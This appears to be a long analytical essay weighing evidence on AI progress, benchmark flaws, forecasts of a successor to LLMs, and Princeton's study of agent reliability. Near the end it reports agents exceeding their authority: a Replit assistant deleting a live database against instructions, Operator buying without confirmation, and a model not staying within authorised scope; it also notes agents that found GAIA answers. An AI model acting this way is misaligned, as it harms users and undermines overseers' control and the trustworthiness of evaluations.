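Some defenders think progress is accelerating, not just steady. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026, examining internal data and unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their estimate that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

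Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Mowshowitz grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points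 a year since August 2025. That is only a little above Epoch's 14. The public evidence for steady progress is much better than the evidence that its speed recently doubled.

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Greenblatt had thought there were good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps a horizon of eight hours by August. He found that progress had been only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. Extrapolating the existing trend would have been more accurate than expecting progress to stall or jump.

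### Tests that were hard when they came out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch published in July 2025. The best model at the time solved about 5% of the original 50. About 14 months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and it soon solved the last problem that no AI had solved. ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of François Chollet's visual puzzles, came out in March 2025. Ordinary LLMs scored zero on the puzzles then and reasoning models scored in single digits, but models now solve nearly all of them.

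Steady progress can produce such a rapid climb. Suppose each year of progress multiplies the odds of a right answer by ten. Under Epoch's formula, if a model scores 9% on a test this year, its successors will score 50% next year, 91% the year after and 99% the year after that. Test makers choose problems that current models fail, so they tend to publish just before the steep part of the climb. The final rise, from 91% to 99%, looks like a slowdown even though the underlying progress was the same. It may be the most valuable year for someone who has to rely on the system, because errors fall from 9% to 1%.

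### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Higher scores are weak evidence of progress if the tests are faulty or the models have seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. To solve one, a model must change the code so that it passes a set of tests. The benchmark was one of the most widely quoted measures of coding ability until OpenAI released an audit in February 2026. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. It also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, in 2026.

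Leaked problems raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct code lower it. The audit found about 82 problems with faulty tests, or 16% of the set. A model that scores well above 84% may therefore have remembered the original fix or guessed what a faulty test required. FrontierMath had errors too, in 42% of its problems across all tiers, so Epoch issued the corrected set.

Epoch's index combines dozens of tests, which limits the effect of any one bad test. METR keeps some of its tasks private and has people review runs in which an agent may have cheated. But most tests share a bias that these precautions don't remove. Test makers prefer self-contained problems that a computer can mark, and developers train models on such problems, so scores on them may rise faster than performance on ordinary work.

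### Naam's comparison with real work

Naam argues that this has already happened. OpenAI and Google now publish how often their researchers' AI agents succeed on tasks of different lengths. He calculates from these figures that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks lasting only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear requests and broken tools. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long.

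A fixed gap would be a weak objection to steady progress, because if horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing. In September 2026 he interpreted OpenAI's figures for January to July as showing no growth in the length of research task its agents could handle. If he is right, test scores rose sharply without any improvement in useful work.

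OpenAI's later figures make it hard to argue that progress stopped completely. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at a given low success rate more than doubled in seven months. Much of the gain may have come after July, so Naam's reading of the earlier period could still be right.

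His November analysis no longer depends on a standstill. He now says the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's tests implied. This is compatible with OpenAI's figures, because agents can succeed more often on long, difficult tasks while the tasks they almost always get right stay short.

Both sides have to allow for changes in the work agents are given. OpenAI warns that researchers may give agents different tasks as the models improve. If researchers hand over harder work each month, the success rate could stay flat even as the agents get better. It could also rise without any improvement in the models if researchers learn to avoid requests that fail. Success also varies by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR avoids the problem of changing work by using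 fixed tasks, but those tasks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of office work, but a few months of data from two companies isn't enough to show that the trend in real work is flatter.

### From a smooth trend to dependable systems

METR fits an exponential curve because it matches past data better than the alternatives. It rejects an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. But it notes that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of where the curve levels off. The trend is therefore good evidence that deep learning had not stalled by 2026, but it doesn't reliably show where progress will stop.

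The trend also describes tasks that agents fail half the time. An airline could not let an assistant with a 50% success rate issue refunds alone, even if it sometimes handled complicated requests. METR pointed out in 2025 that agents still couldn't reliably do fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's, even though their horizons were growing rapidly. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. It expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so.

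METR's curve gives a rough idea of what that would mean. If an agent had a 50% horizon of 16 hours and $\beta$ were 1, its 80% horizon would be four hours, about what METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview. Its 99% horizon would be 16 hours divided by 99, or just under ten minutes. To reach 99% on an eight-hour task, it would need a 50% horizon of 792 hours, which would take a little under two years at one doubling every four months.

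Someone who trusts the trend can accept that agents are unreliable today and still expect them to do a full day's software work with few errors by about 2028. That forecast assumes that the curve keeps its shape close to 100%, where METR has too few tasks to check it, and that everyday work resembles self-contained problems with clear instructions.

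## The case that the investment would carry over to a successor

That forecast may prove wrong, and LLMs may never become dependable. Some writers argue that general AI would still arrive only a little later, because the chips, people and money that LLMs attracted would move to whatever replaced them. This argument doesn't depend on deep learning succeeding, so they can accept that today's models are a dead end. They are right only if someone finds a better method fairly soon and the existing investment speeds up its development.

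### A comment from 2017

In *Performance Trends in AI* (2017), the blogger Sarah Constantin collected scores over time for chess, Go, Atari games, image and speech recognition, translation and language tests to see whether progress had jumped when deep learning arrived. She found a jump in image and speech recognition, but no clear gain over the existing trend on the language tests with enough history to plot. She concluded that there was no evidence in the record that the deep-learning algorithms of the day would lead to general AI in the near future.

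A reader replied in a comment that progress towards general AI was under way if one counted indirect progress. Funding was growing and computers were getting faster. Programs could also recognise images and speech well by then, so anyone who built a good symbolic reasoning system could connect it to them. The commenter thought that robots, drones and smart cars that needed a better "brain" would give more people a reason to build one. Machine learning itself had similarly benefited from the internet, databases and operating systems, whose inventors were mostly working on something else.

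Less than five months after Constantin's post, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all of today's LLMs. It soon broke the trend she had found in language, and it ran on the graphics chips that deep learning already used. The commenter was right that a field can be closer to an advance than its test scores suggest, but expected symbolic AI to benefit. The advance was another kind of neural network, and equipment carries over most easily between similar methods.

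### Scott Alexander's argument

Alexander made the fullest case in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026. He was answering people who say that LLMs can never become AGI, that AGI needs a new "paradigm", and that it is therefore too far away to worry about. He accepts the need for a new paradigm for the sake of argument, but disputes that the conclusion follows.

He first considers how large a change AGI would need. He lists the landmarks that led to modern LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and models that reason in steps in 2024. He treats the list as a family tree and asks where AGI would branch off. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. LeCun would place the branch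 after deep learning but before LLMs, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. So the missing idea might be about as big as the transformer, or at most as big as deep learning itself.

Next he estimates how long an idea of that size might take, using only the time since the last one. The calculation gives a 25% chance of one within three to five years, which is about when people who expect LLMs to become AGI think that will happen.

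Alexander also argues that a new idea could be developed faster than the transformer was. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. If someone invented a better method in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain.

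He doesn't expect laboratories to look hard for an alternative while more computation still improves LLMs. If that stopped, he predicts "a few months of confusion" while they tried existing proposals. Progress would then resume where LLMs had left off, at the same rate. He concludes that extrapolating from LLMs is the best way to forecast AI in general, even if LLMs never become AGI.

Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gave a shorter version of this argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to openparliament.ca, he said a missing advance might take ten years, but that five years earlier people had thought AI that talks as it does today was 20 years away, and then someone came up with the transformer. His dates are slightly off, because the transformer was published five years before chatbots of today's kind appeared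 in late 2022. His example is good evidence that a known idea can produce results quickly with enough computation, but weak evidence that someone will soon find a new one.

### The estimate from elapsed time

Alexander's calculation uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it already has. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from the same month, he illustrates it with geysers. Someone who knows only when a geyser last erupted can judge that an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely if the last one was 100,000 years ago, but quite likely if it was ten minutes ago.

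To get a formula, let $T$ be the number of years since the last breakthrough and $L$ the full interval between that breakthrough and the next. Someone with no other information has no reason to think that today is early or late in the interval, so the fraction $T/L$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The next breakthrough comes within $t$ years if $L$ is at most $T+t$, or in other words if $T/L$ is at least $T/(T+t)$. The chance of that is

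$$1 - \frac{T}{T+t} = \frac{t}{T+t}.$$

The chance reaches one quarter when $t$ is a third of $T$, and one half when $t$ equals $T$. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of another advance of that size is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old by Alexander's dating, so the chance of an advance comparable to it is 25% within a little over five years and 50% within sixteen.

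| Chance of the next advance within | One like the transformer ($T = 9$) | One like deep learning ($T = 16$) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% |
| 20 years | 69% | 56% |

Alexander emphasizes the short waits, but the same formula makes long ones likely too. It gives a 31% chance that nothing as big as the transformer appears within 20 years, and a 44% chance that nothing as big as deep learning does. It also gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years for the first and 144 for the second. These numbers support his claim that nobody can rule out a successor soon, but the median dates, 2035 and 2042, are too late to support the stronger claim that a dead end would cause little delay. To argue for a short delay, he has to rely on the laboratories already having a good replacement.

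### Which breakthroughs count

The formula's answer depends heavily on which breakthroughs people include when they draw up a list afterwards. If the last one was step-by-step reasoning in 2024, the median wait is two years and the 25% point is eight months. Alexander's list also leaves out backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each weight, which became popular in 1986 and is still used to train neural networks. Without it, his list has a 43-year gap from 1967 to 2010. Someone who applied the formula in 1983 would have calculated a median wait of 16 years, but the actual wait was 27. A forecast that can be off by a decade is not much use for planning, though this miss doesn't refute the formula, which gave a 37% chance of waiting at least that long.

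People also don't recognise a breakthrough when it happens. In 2017 the transformer was introduced as a better way to translate sentences. The idea needed for AGI may already be published, which would help Alexander's case, but laboratories would still have to pick it out from all the other proposals that looked promising in small experiments.

The formula also predicts when some advance of a certain size will arrive, but that advance may not be the one that was missing. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems that researchers would have to solve: planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, learning from less data, generalisation and reliability. If the solutions came independently, each on the transformer's timetable, the median wait for all six would be about 73 years. If there were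 only two problems, it would be about 22 years.

The wait would probably be shorter than that, because the problems overlap. A system that generalised well would need less data and probably be more reliable. The essay's claim that LLMs have made no progress on any of the six problems is also too strong, since Rabanser and colleagues measured small gains in reliability. Still, Alexander's dates depend on one idea being enough, and he gives no reason to think it is.

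### Whether the next idea is harder to find

Researchers usually find the easy ideas first, so the next one may take longer than the last. Alexander replies that fields also attract more researchers over time, and that the two effects usually cancel out, leaving the time between advances roughly constant. He adds that the number of researchers has grown faster in AI than in any other science, and that AI systems will soon add to that number. He therefore expects the next advance to come sooner than the formula predicts.

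He gives no figures for this growth or for how much harder the problems have become, and the reply depends on both. If ten times as many people work on a problem that is ten times as hard, the wait stays the same, but it gets much longer if the problem is a hundred times as hard. The number of people working on alternatives matters more than the total, and most of the recent growth may have been in work on LLMs.

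Alexander recommends Lindy's law for "conditions of true ignorance", and says that forecasters who understand a process should model it instead. But once he adjusts for the growth in researchers, he is no longer ignorant. A sceptic can then adjust for other things too, such as the decades people have already spent trying to make machines learn continually as they work.

### Whether laboratories could switch quickly

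The chips in today's data centres are fastest when they do the same arithmetic on huge blocks of numbers at once, so they suit a neural network like LeCun's V-JEPA. A symbolic program that takes many small, varied steps, each depending on the last, would gain much less from them. Alexander's point about computing power is therefore weaker if the successor needs symbolic methods, as Marcus argues, than if it resembles an LLM.

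Computer chess partly tests the claim that a new method would start where the old one stopped. Constantin noted that Giraffe, a deep-learning chess program from 2015, played at about the level of ordinary chess programs from the late 1990s, more than 15 years behind. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had trained on thousands of Google's AI chips, beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. So a method can start far behind and catch up in about two years once a rich company puts enough computation into it. However, chess is an unusually easy case because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine who won, while most office work has no comparable way to practice and score the results.

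Alexander's own history of the airspeed record, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, is less encouraging. He describes propellers giving way to turbojets and then to faster engines, each taking over as the last reached its limit. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. AI laboratories could face the same problem if LLMs stopped improving, because investors might withdraw their money just when the laboratories needed it to try something else. The data centres would still exist, but someone would have to pay to run them.

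### Steven Byrnes's version

Alexander expects laboratories to change course when LLMs stop improving. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks LLMs could keep improving and still lack something essential. If that happened, no stall would prompt laboratories to change course.

Byrnes wrote *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* in 2023 for people who took the limits of LLMs as proof that advanced AI was nothing to worry about. He predicted that LLMs would level off before they could transform the world. But he pointed out that AI had changed beyond recognition in the previous 10 or 20 years, and he thought another 10 or 20 would be more than enough for someone to invent, refine and scale up a new technique.

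In June 2026 he added a correction saying that he stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". He noted that each new version of Stockfish easily beats the one before, but no version is going to take over the world. LLMs might likewise keep getting better at some things while always remaining bad at others that matter more. On a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, a chess program would get stuck at 50% however well it played. Thane Ruthenis had drawn much the same distinction in *A Bear Case*.

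With the correction, Byrnes claims only that LLMs will fall short of a high bar, which leaves room for them to keep improving. His example, in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and builds it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. A system could fail at that and still handle an airline's refunds well.

He has never published his full case against LLMs, partly because he doesn't want to help anyone build a more dangerous system. Part of it appears in the discussion of his March 2026 post, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He imagines training an LLM on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) removed, then giving it textbooks on the subject to read as it works. He predicts that it could not go beyond what the books contain. Weeks of study change the connections in a student's brain,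 so sentences that were gibberish in the first week make sense in the fourth. An LLM's weights stay fixed while it reads, and he thinks its own notes would be as unintelligible to it as the books.

Another researcher in the discussion agreed that current models would fail the test but thought later ones might pass. A model that writes out its reasoning can build on each step, and reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that it can use later. Nobody has run the experiment. Another commenter pointed to work by Sakana AI on a network that turns a document directly into changes to an LLM's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. If he is wrong, the missing piece may be something added to LLMs, in which case nearly all of the investment would carry over.

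Byrnes himself expects a very different algorithm. He argues that such an algorithm must exist because the human brain runs one. The same basic brain design, specified by a fairly small genome, allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets without being redesigned for each. He guesses that a comparable AI could train from scratch on about one gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the computation that went into LLMs in 2022. He thinks that once the method did anything impressive, it would need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research to surpass people at nearly everything. He puts its arrival "probably 5–25 years" away, without much confidence.

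These estimates come largely from his reading of how the brain works, which neuroscientists still dispute. He also concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after people could have found them, though he offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. The brain is good evidence that a better learning algorithm is possible, but not that anyone is close to finding it.

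Byrnes and Alexander agree that AGI could be only years away even if LLMs are a dead end, but Byrnes's reasons do little to justify the spending. If one graphics card is enough for the successor, it won't need the data centres. He thinks progress depends on researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find, and most of the hundreds of billions of dollars has been spent on other things.

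Some of the investment in LLMs might still carry over if they help researchers invent their successor. Alexander expects AI systems to speed up the search for one. Byrnes expects them to help only as much as earlier research tools did, such as Google or the programming library PyTorch. The acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic was in research on improving LLMs, and nobody has measured how much LLMs help with finding a different approach.

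## Whether systems become more reliable as they become more capable

LLMs won't need a successor if each new generation comes closer to working without supervision. The scores and time horizons that defenders cite can't show whether this is happening, because nearly all of them are average success rates. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure what those averages leave out. They found a small overall gain in reliability, with large gains on some measures and almost none on others.

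### The tasks and the measurements

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model ran as an agent on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, opening files and reasoning in several steps, each with one checkable answer. τ-bench ("tau-bench") simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings, cancel them or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the remaining 26.

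The researchers ran every agent on every task five times under identical conditions, then changed the conditions. They had another model, GPT-4o, reword each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. They also altered the format of the data that the agent's tools returned, and gave the tools a 20% chance of failing. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the record of each agent's actions for broken rules, such as a skipped identity check or a refund of the wrong amount.

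The researchers calculated twelve metrics from these runs and grouped them into four dimensions borrowed from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *New Paper*, their blog post about the study, that they chose the metrics before running any experiments so that their expectations of slow progress wouldn't influence the selection.

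The table averages the scores from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* for the five least accurate and the five most accurate of the 15 agents. The first group completes 33% of tasks on average and the second 77%. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Least accurate five | Most accurate five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same result on repeated attempts | 0.71 | 0.81 |
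| | Action types | Same mix of actions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| | Action order | Same sequence of actions | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| | Resources | Similar cost and time | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches success rate | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| | Discrimination | More confidence in successes than in failures | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.57 | 0.81 |
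| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| | Prompts | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| | Harm | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, the Brier score and robustness. The researchers leave out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. The score rises from 0.73 in the less accurate group to 0.85 in the more accurate one.

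Calibration improved the most. Older agents often gave wrong answers with high confidence, while the confidence of recent ones, especially the Claude models, is closer to their real success rate. The share of tasks on which an agent broke a rule also fell, from 15% in the first group to 3% in the second, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation on τ-bench.

Discrimination matters more to anyone who wants to remove the human checker. With a well-calibrated assistant, an airline can know that about 20 of every 100 replies will be wrong, but it needs discrimination to find the 20. The metric is the chance that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent scores only 0.57, while the least accurate scores 0.73. Discrimination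 has generally improved on τ-bench, but from a very low level. With most models, if the airline sent only the least confident replies to a clerk, it would catch few more errors than if it picked replies at random.

Consistency barely changed. Agents tend to choose the same kinds of action each time but carry them out in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. The order of the steps won't matter to a customer who gets the right refund, but it might matter to an auditor.

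Agents handled broken tools well but reworded instructions less well. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept only 77% of its accuracy after rewording, which would lower it from 68.5% to about 53%. People phrase the same request in different ways, so in ordinary use this weakness would show up more often than tools that fail 20% of the time.

### Why customer service improved more than open-ended research

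Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it an overall score of 0.89 on τ-bench's airline tasks and 0.79 on GAIA. Its consistency was 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA.

One possible reason is that an airline's booking system offers only a few valid actions. An agent that slightly misreads a request may still make the right database call. On the open web, the same misreading can start a completely different search, and each later step builds on it. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation, since the two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty and scoring.

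If it is right, developers can make agents more dependable by limiting what they can do. This helps an airline handle refunds, but it helps less with making agents dependable in general, because general capability includes unfamiliar tasks that lack such structure.

Performance can look just as uneven in everyday use. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, describes an agent that easily booked him a slot at his local recycling centre, then spent 45 minutes failing to look into flights for a business trip. At an Anthropic demonstration, he saw another agent that struggled to sort spreadsheet data but later built a sophisticated budget forecast. A few anecdotes can't establish how often this happens, but they show why users can't assume an agent that manages a hard task will manage an easier one.

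### A perfect score for an agent that always fails

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to what most people mean by reliable, and its formula has a surprising consequence. If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

$$(2p-1)^2.$$

The researchers average this score over all tasks. The score is 0 at $p = 0.5$, because the next attempt is equally likely to succeed or fail, and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ at $p = 0.9$. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does an agent that always fails, since $(2 \times 0 - 1)^2 = 1$.

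The researchers intended this. They wanted to measure consistency separately from accuracy, and a predictable failure is easier to manage than an erratic one.

Outcome consistency scores make weak and strong agents hard to compare. The least accurate agent on GAIA answers 12.9% of the questions correctly and scores 0.84. Three of the strongest agents, with accuracies of 68.5%, 73.3% and 79.2%, also score 0.84. The weak agent got its score mostly by failing the same questions every time. For the same reason, some models looked more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions than on its easier ones.

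The weakest agent's accuracy guaranteed part of its 0.84. An agent with average accuracy $a$ can't score below $(2a-1)^2$, which it would get if its chance of success were the same on every task. This minimum is 0.55 for the weakest agent but only 0.14 for the agent with 68.5% accuracy. One way to allow for the difference, which is not the researchers' own, is to calculate what fraction of the distance from its minimum to 1 each agent covers. The weakest agent then scores 0.64, and the three strong ones score between 0.76 and 0.81.

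Applying this adjustment to all the agents on GAIA slightly widens the gap between weak and strong agents. Without it, the seven agents with accuracy below 35% average 0.71 and the five above 60% average 0.79. With it, the averages are 0.63 and 0.74. The unadjusted formula therefore understates the improvement, but the gap is still modest after the adjustment.

The Brier score has the opposite bias. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent that always reported 100% confidence would get a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so its score would rise as it got better at the tasks, even if it got no better at predicting its mistakes. The most accurate agent on GAIA has a Brier score of 0.80, about what it would have got by always reporting 100% confidence. If it had reported 79% confidence every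 time, it would have scored 0.84.

Differences in the Brier score account for about 70% of the gap in overall reliability between the two groups in the table. Because the Brier score partly depends on accuracy, some of the apparent gain in reliability is the gain in accuracy counted again.

### How much weight the study can bear

The study originally used a different consistency formula, which gave a task 0 unless all five attempts had the same result, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got no more credit than one that succeeded three times. After four readers independently reported the error, the researchers corrected it, and four successes out of five now score 0.36. Five attempts are still few. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would average 0.2 on the corrected metric instead of 0, because five attempts can't split evenly.

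The researchers also discovered that agents could find the answers to GAIA. The answers were in a file the agents could open and in copies online, and some folder names revealed which test it was. The final version closes these loopholes. It also adds a missing software component whose absence had made agents fail every task with an Excel file, so some of the failures attributed to agents in the first results were caused by faults in the test.

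These changes also altered how the general and customer service tasks compare. Kahn reported in March 2026 that reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on the general tasks and only one-seventh as fast in customer service. In the final version, customer service shows the larger gains in reliability. The researchers had also added newer models, so it isn't clear which change mattered most. The general finding that reliability trails accuracy held after all the changes, but anyone who wants to rely on the contrast between the two kinds of task should wait until someone replicates it.

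Newer models may also have looked less consistent because of temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. The researchers set it to zero where they could, but providers don't let users set it for reasoning models, so those models ran at their default temperature. Reasoning models are common among the newer releases, so some older models may have had an advantage on consistency, though the study can't show how large it was.

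Two sets of tasks are a narrow sample of what people ask agents to do. There are only 26 airline tasks, so each one accounts for almost four percentage points. The group also tried only one scaffold on each set, a scaffold being the software that connects a model to its tools. Products such as Claude Code might do better. An LLM judged whether agents had broken rules, and it also makes mistakes.

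### Longer tasks at 80%, and freelance work

METR's measurements suggest much faster progress. METR publishes both a 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, and an 80% horizon, the length it completes four times out of five. On METR's original tests, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about eleven times shorter. Claude Mythos Preview later reached an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

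That is almost seven times as long, though METR had revised its tests in between. The revision raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 56%. If it had the same effect here, the 80% horizon would still have grown more than fourfold within months. The 80% figure for Mythos Preview is easier to trust than its 50% figure of "at least 16 hours", because METR has many more tasks that take people about three hours. Without a firm 50% figure, however, no one can tell whether the gap between the two horizons has narrowed.

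Agents do worse on freelance work. The Remote Labor Index, launched in October 2025 by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, contains 240 projects that people had been paid to do, in fields such as design and architecture. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a client would pay for it. A beautiful drawing of a window fails if the dimensions are wrong. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best score as of mid-2026 was 4.17%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

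The best agent at launch scored 2.5%, or six whole projects. The increase since then, to ten projects, could easily be luck. METR gave the same Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on its mostly software-related tasks. An agent can therefore succeed at half of the long tasks in one field and almost none of the paid projects in others. An 80% horizon measured in software doesn't apply to architecture.

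METR's rising horizons and Princeton's nearly flat consistency scores can both be correct, because METR counts failures, while Princeton mostly measures whether an agent fails a task every time or only sometimes. Suppose an older agent attempts 100 tasks and always succeeds on 20, always fails on 40 and has an even chance on the other 40. A newer agent always succeeds on 55, always fails on 5 and also has an even chance on 40.

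| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 40% | 75% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Failures per 100 tasks | 60 | 25 |
| Failures that could have gone either way | 20 | 20 |

The newer agent is better, and METR would give it a longer horizon at any success rate. Its consistency hasn't changed, because it improved only on tasks that the older agent always failed. Those tasks accounted for two-thirds of the older agent's failures, and someone could have learned to avoid them. Four-fifths of the newer agent's failures are on tasks that it sometimes completes.

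Real agents show a similar mixture. On METR's tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at some, always failed at others and had mixed results on the rest. With six attempts at each task, GPT-5 would score between 0.67 and 0.81 under Princeton's formula, about where many agents score in the Princeton study.

People who cite METR's figures as evidence that agents are becoming dependable are right that agents fail less often. That is a real gain even if the failures are as erratic as before, because an airline with 25 wrong replies has fewer angry customers than one with 60. But the airline still needs the clerk until the remaining failures are either very rare or easy to identify in advance, and METR's horizons don't measure how easy they are to identify.

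### Agents that exceed their authority

A more capable agent can do more damage when it ignores a limit. Cases like this led Rabanser and colleagues to study reliability. In one, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation.

The compliance scores suggest that recent models break rules less often, at least in routine customer service. Yet in September 2026, OpenAI shelved its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model, to the public in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

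The decision is good evidence that a leading developer considered a reliability problem serious enough to hold back a new model. But it is weak evidence that reliability is getting worse, because a company might shelve a model that breaks rules less often than its predecessor if each violation could do more harm, or if the company had raised its standards. A model's record with airline refunds also reveals little about how it behaves with wider powers, so the improvement in Princeton's tests is compatible with the failure in OpenAI's.

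### Whether enough capability would make reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues accept that capability would bring reliability if an agent became perfect, because an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim to be certain every time. But they say current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can still differ in how predictable their failures are.

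They add that people keep inventing harder tests as models improve, so models will stay far from perfect for the foreseeable future. This is true of research but less so of a fixed job. Handling airline refunds doesn't get harder as models improve, so an agent could become nearly perfect at it while still failing many of the latest tests.

The accuracy a system needs depends on the stakes. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues say that for unsupervised, high-stakes work, erratic failures would stop mattering only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. For an airline with 1,000 requests a day, 99% accuracy means ten wrong replies a day, 99.9% means one, and 99.999% means one every hundred days. They don't think LLM-based agents are on track to reach that range, but this is their judgment, and the study didn't measure it.

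They also acknowledge that they could be wrong, since the overall reliability score would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising in a straight line. They expect instead that each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the last, so that going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. On that view, if unreliability halved every two years, each tenfold cut would take between six and seven years. Two years of data aren't enough to tell which pattern the score will follow.

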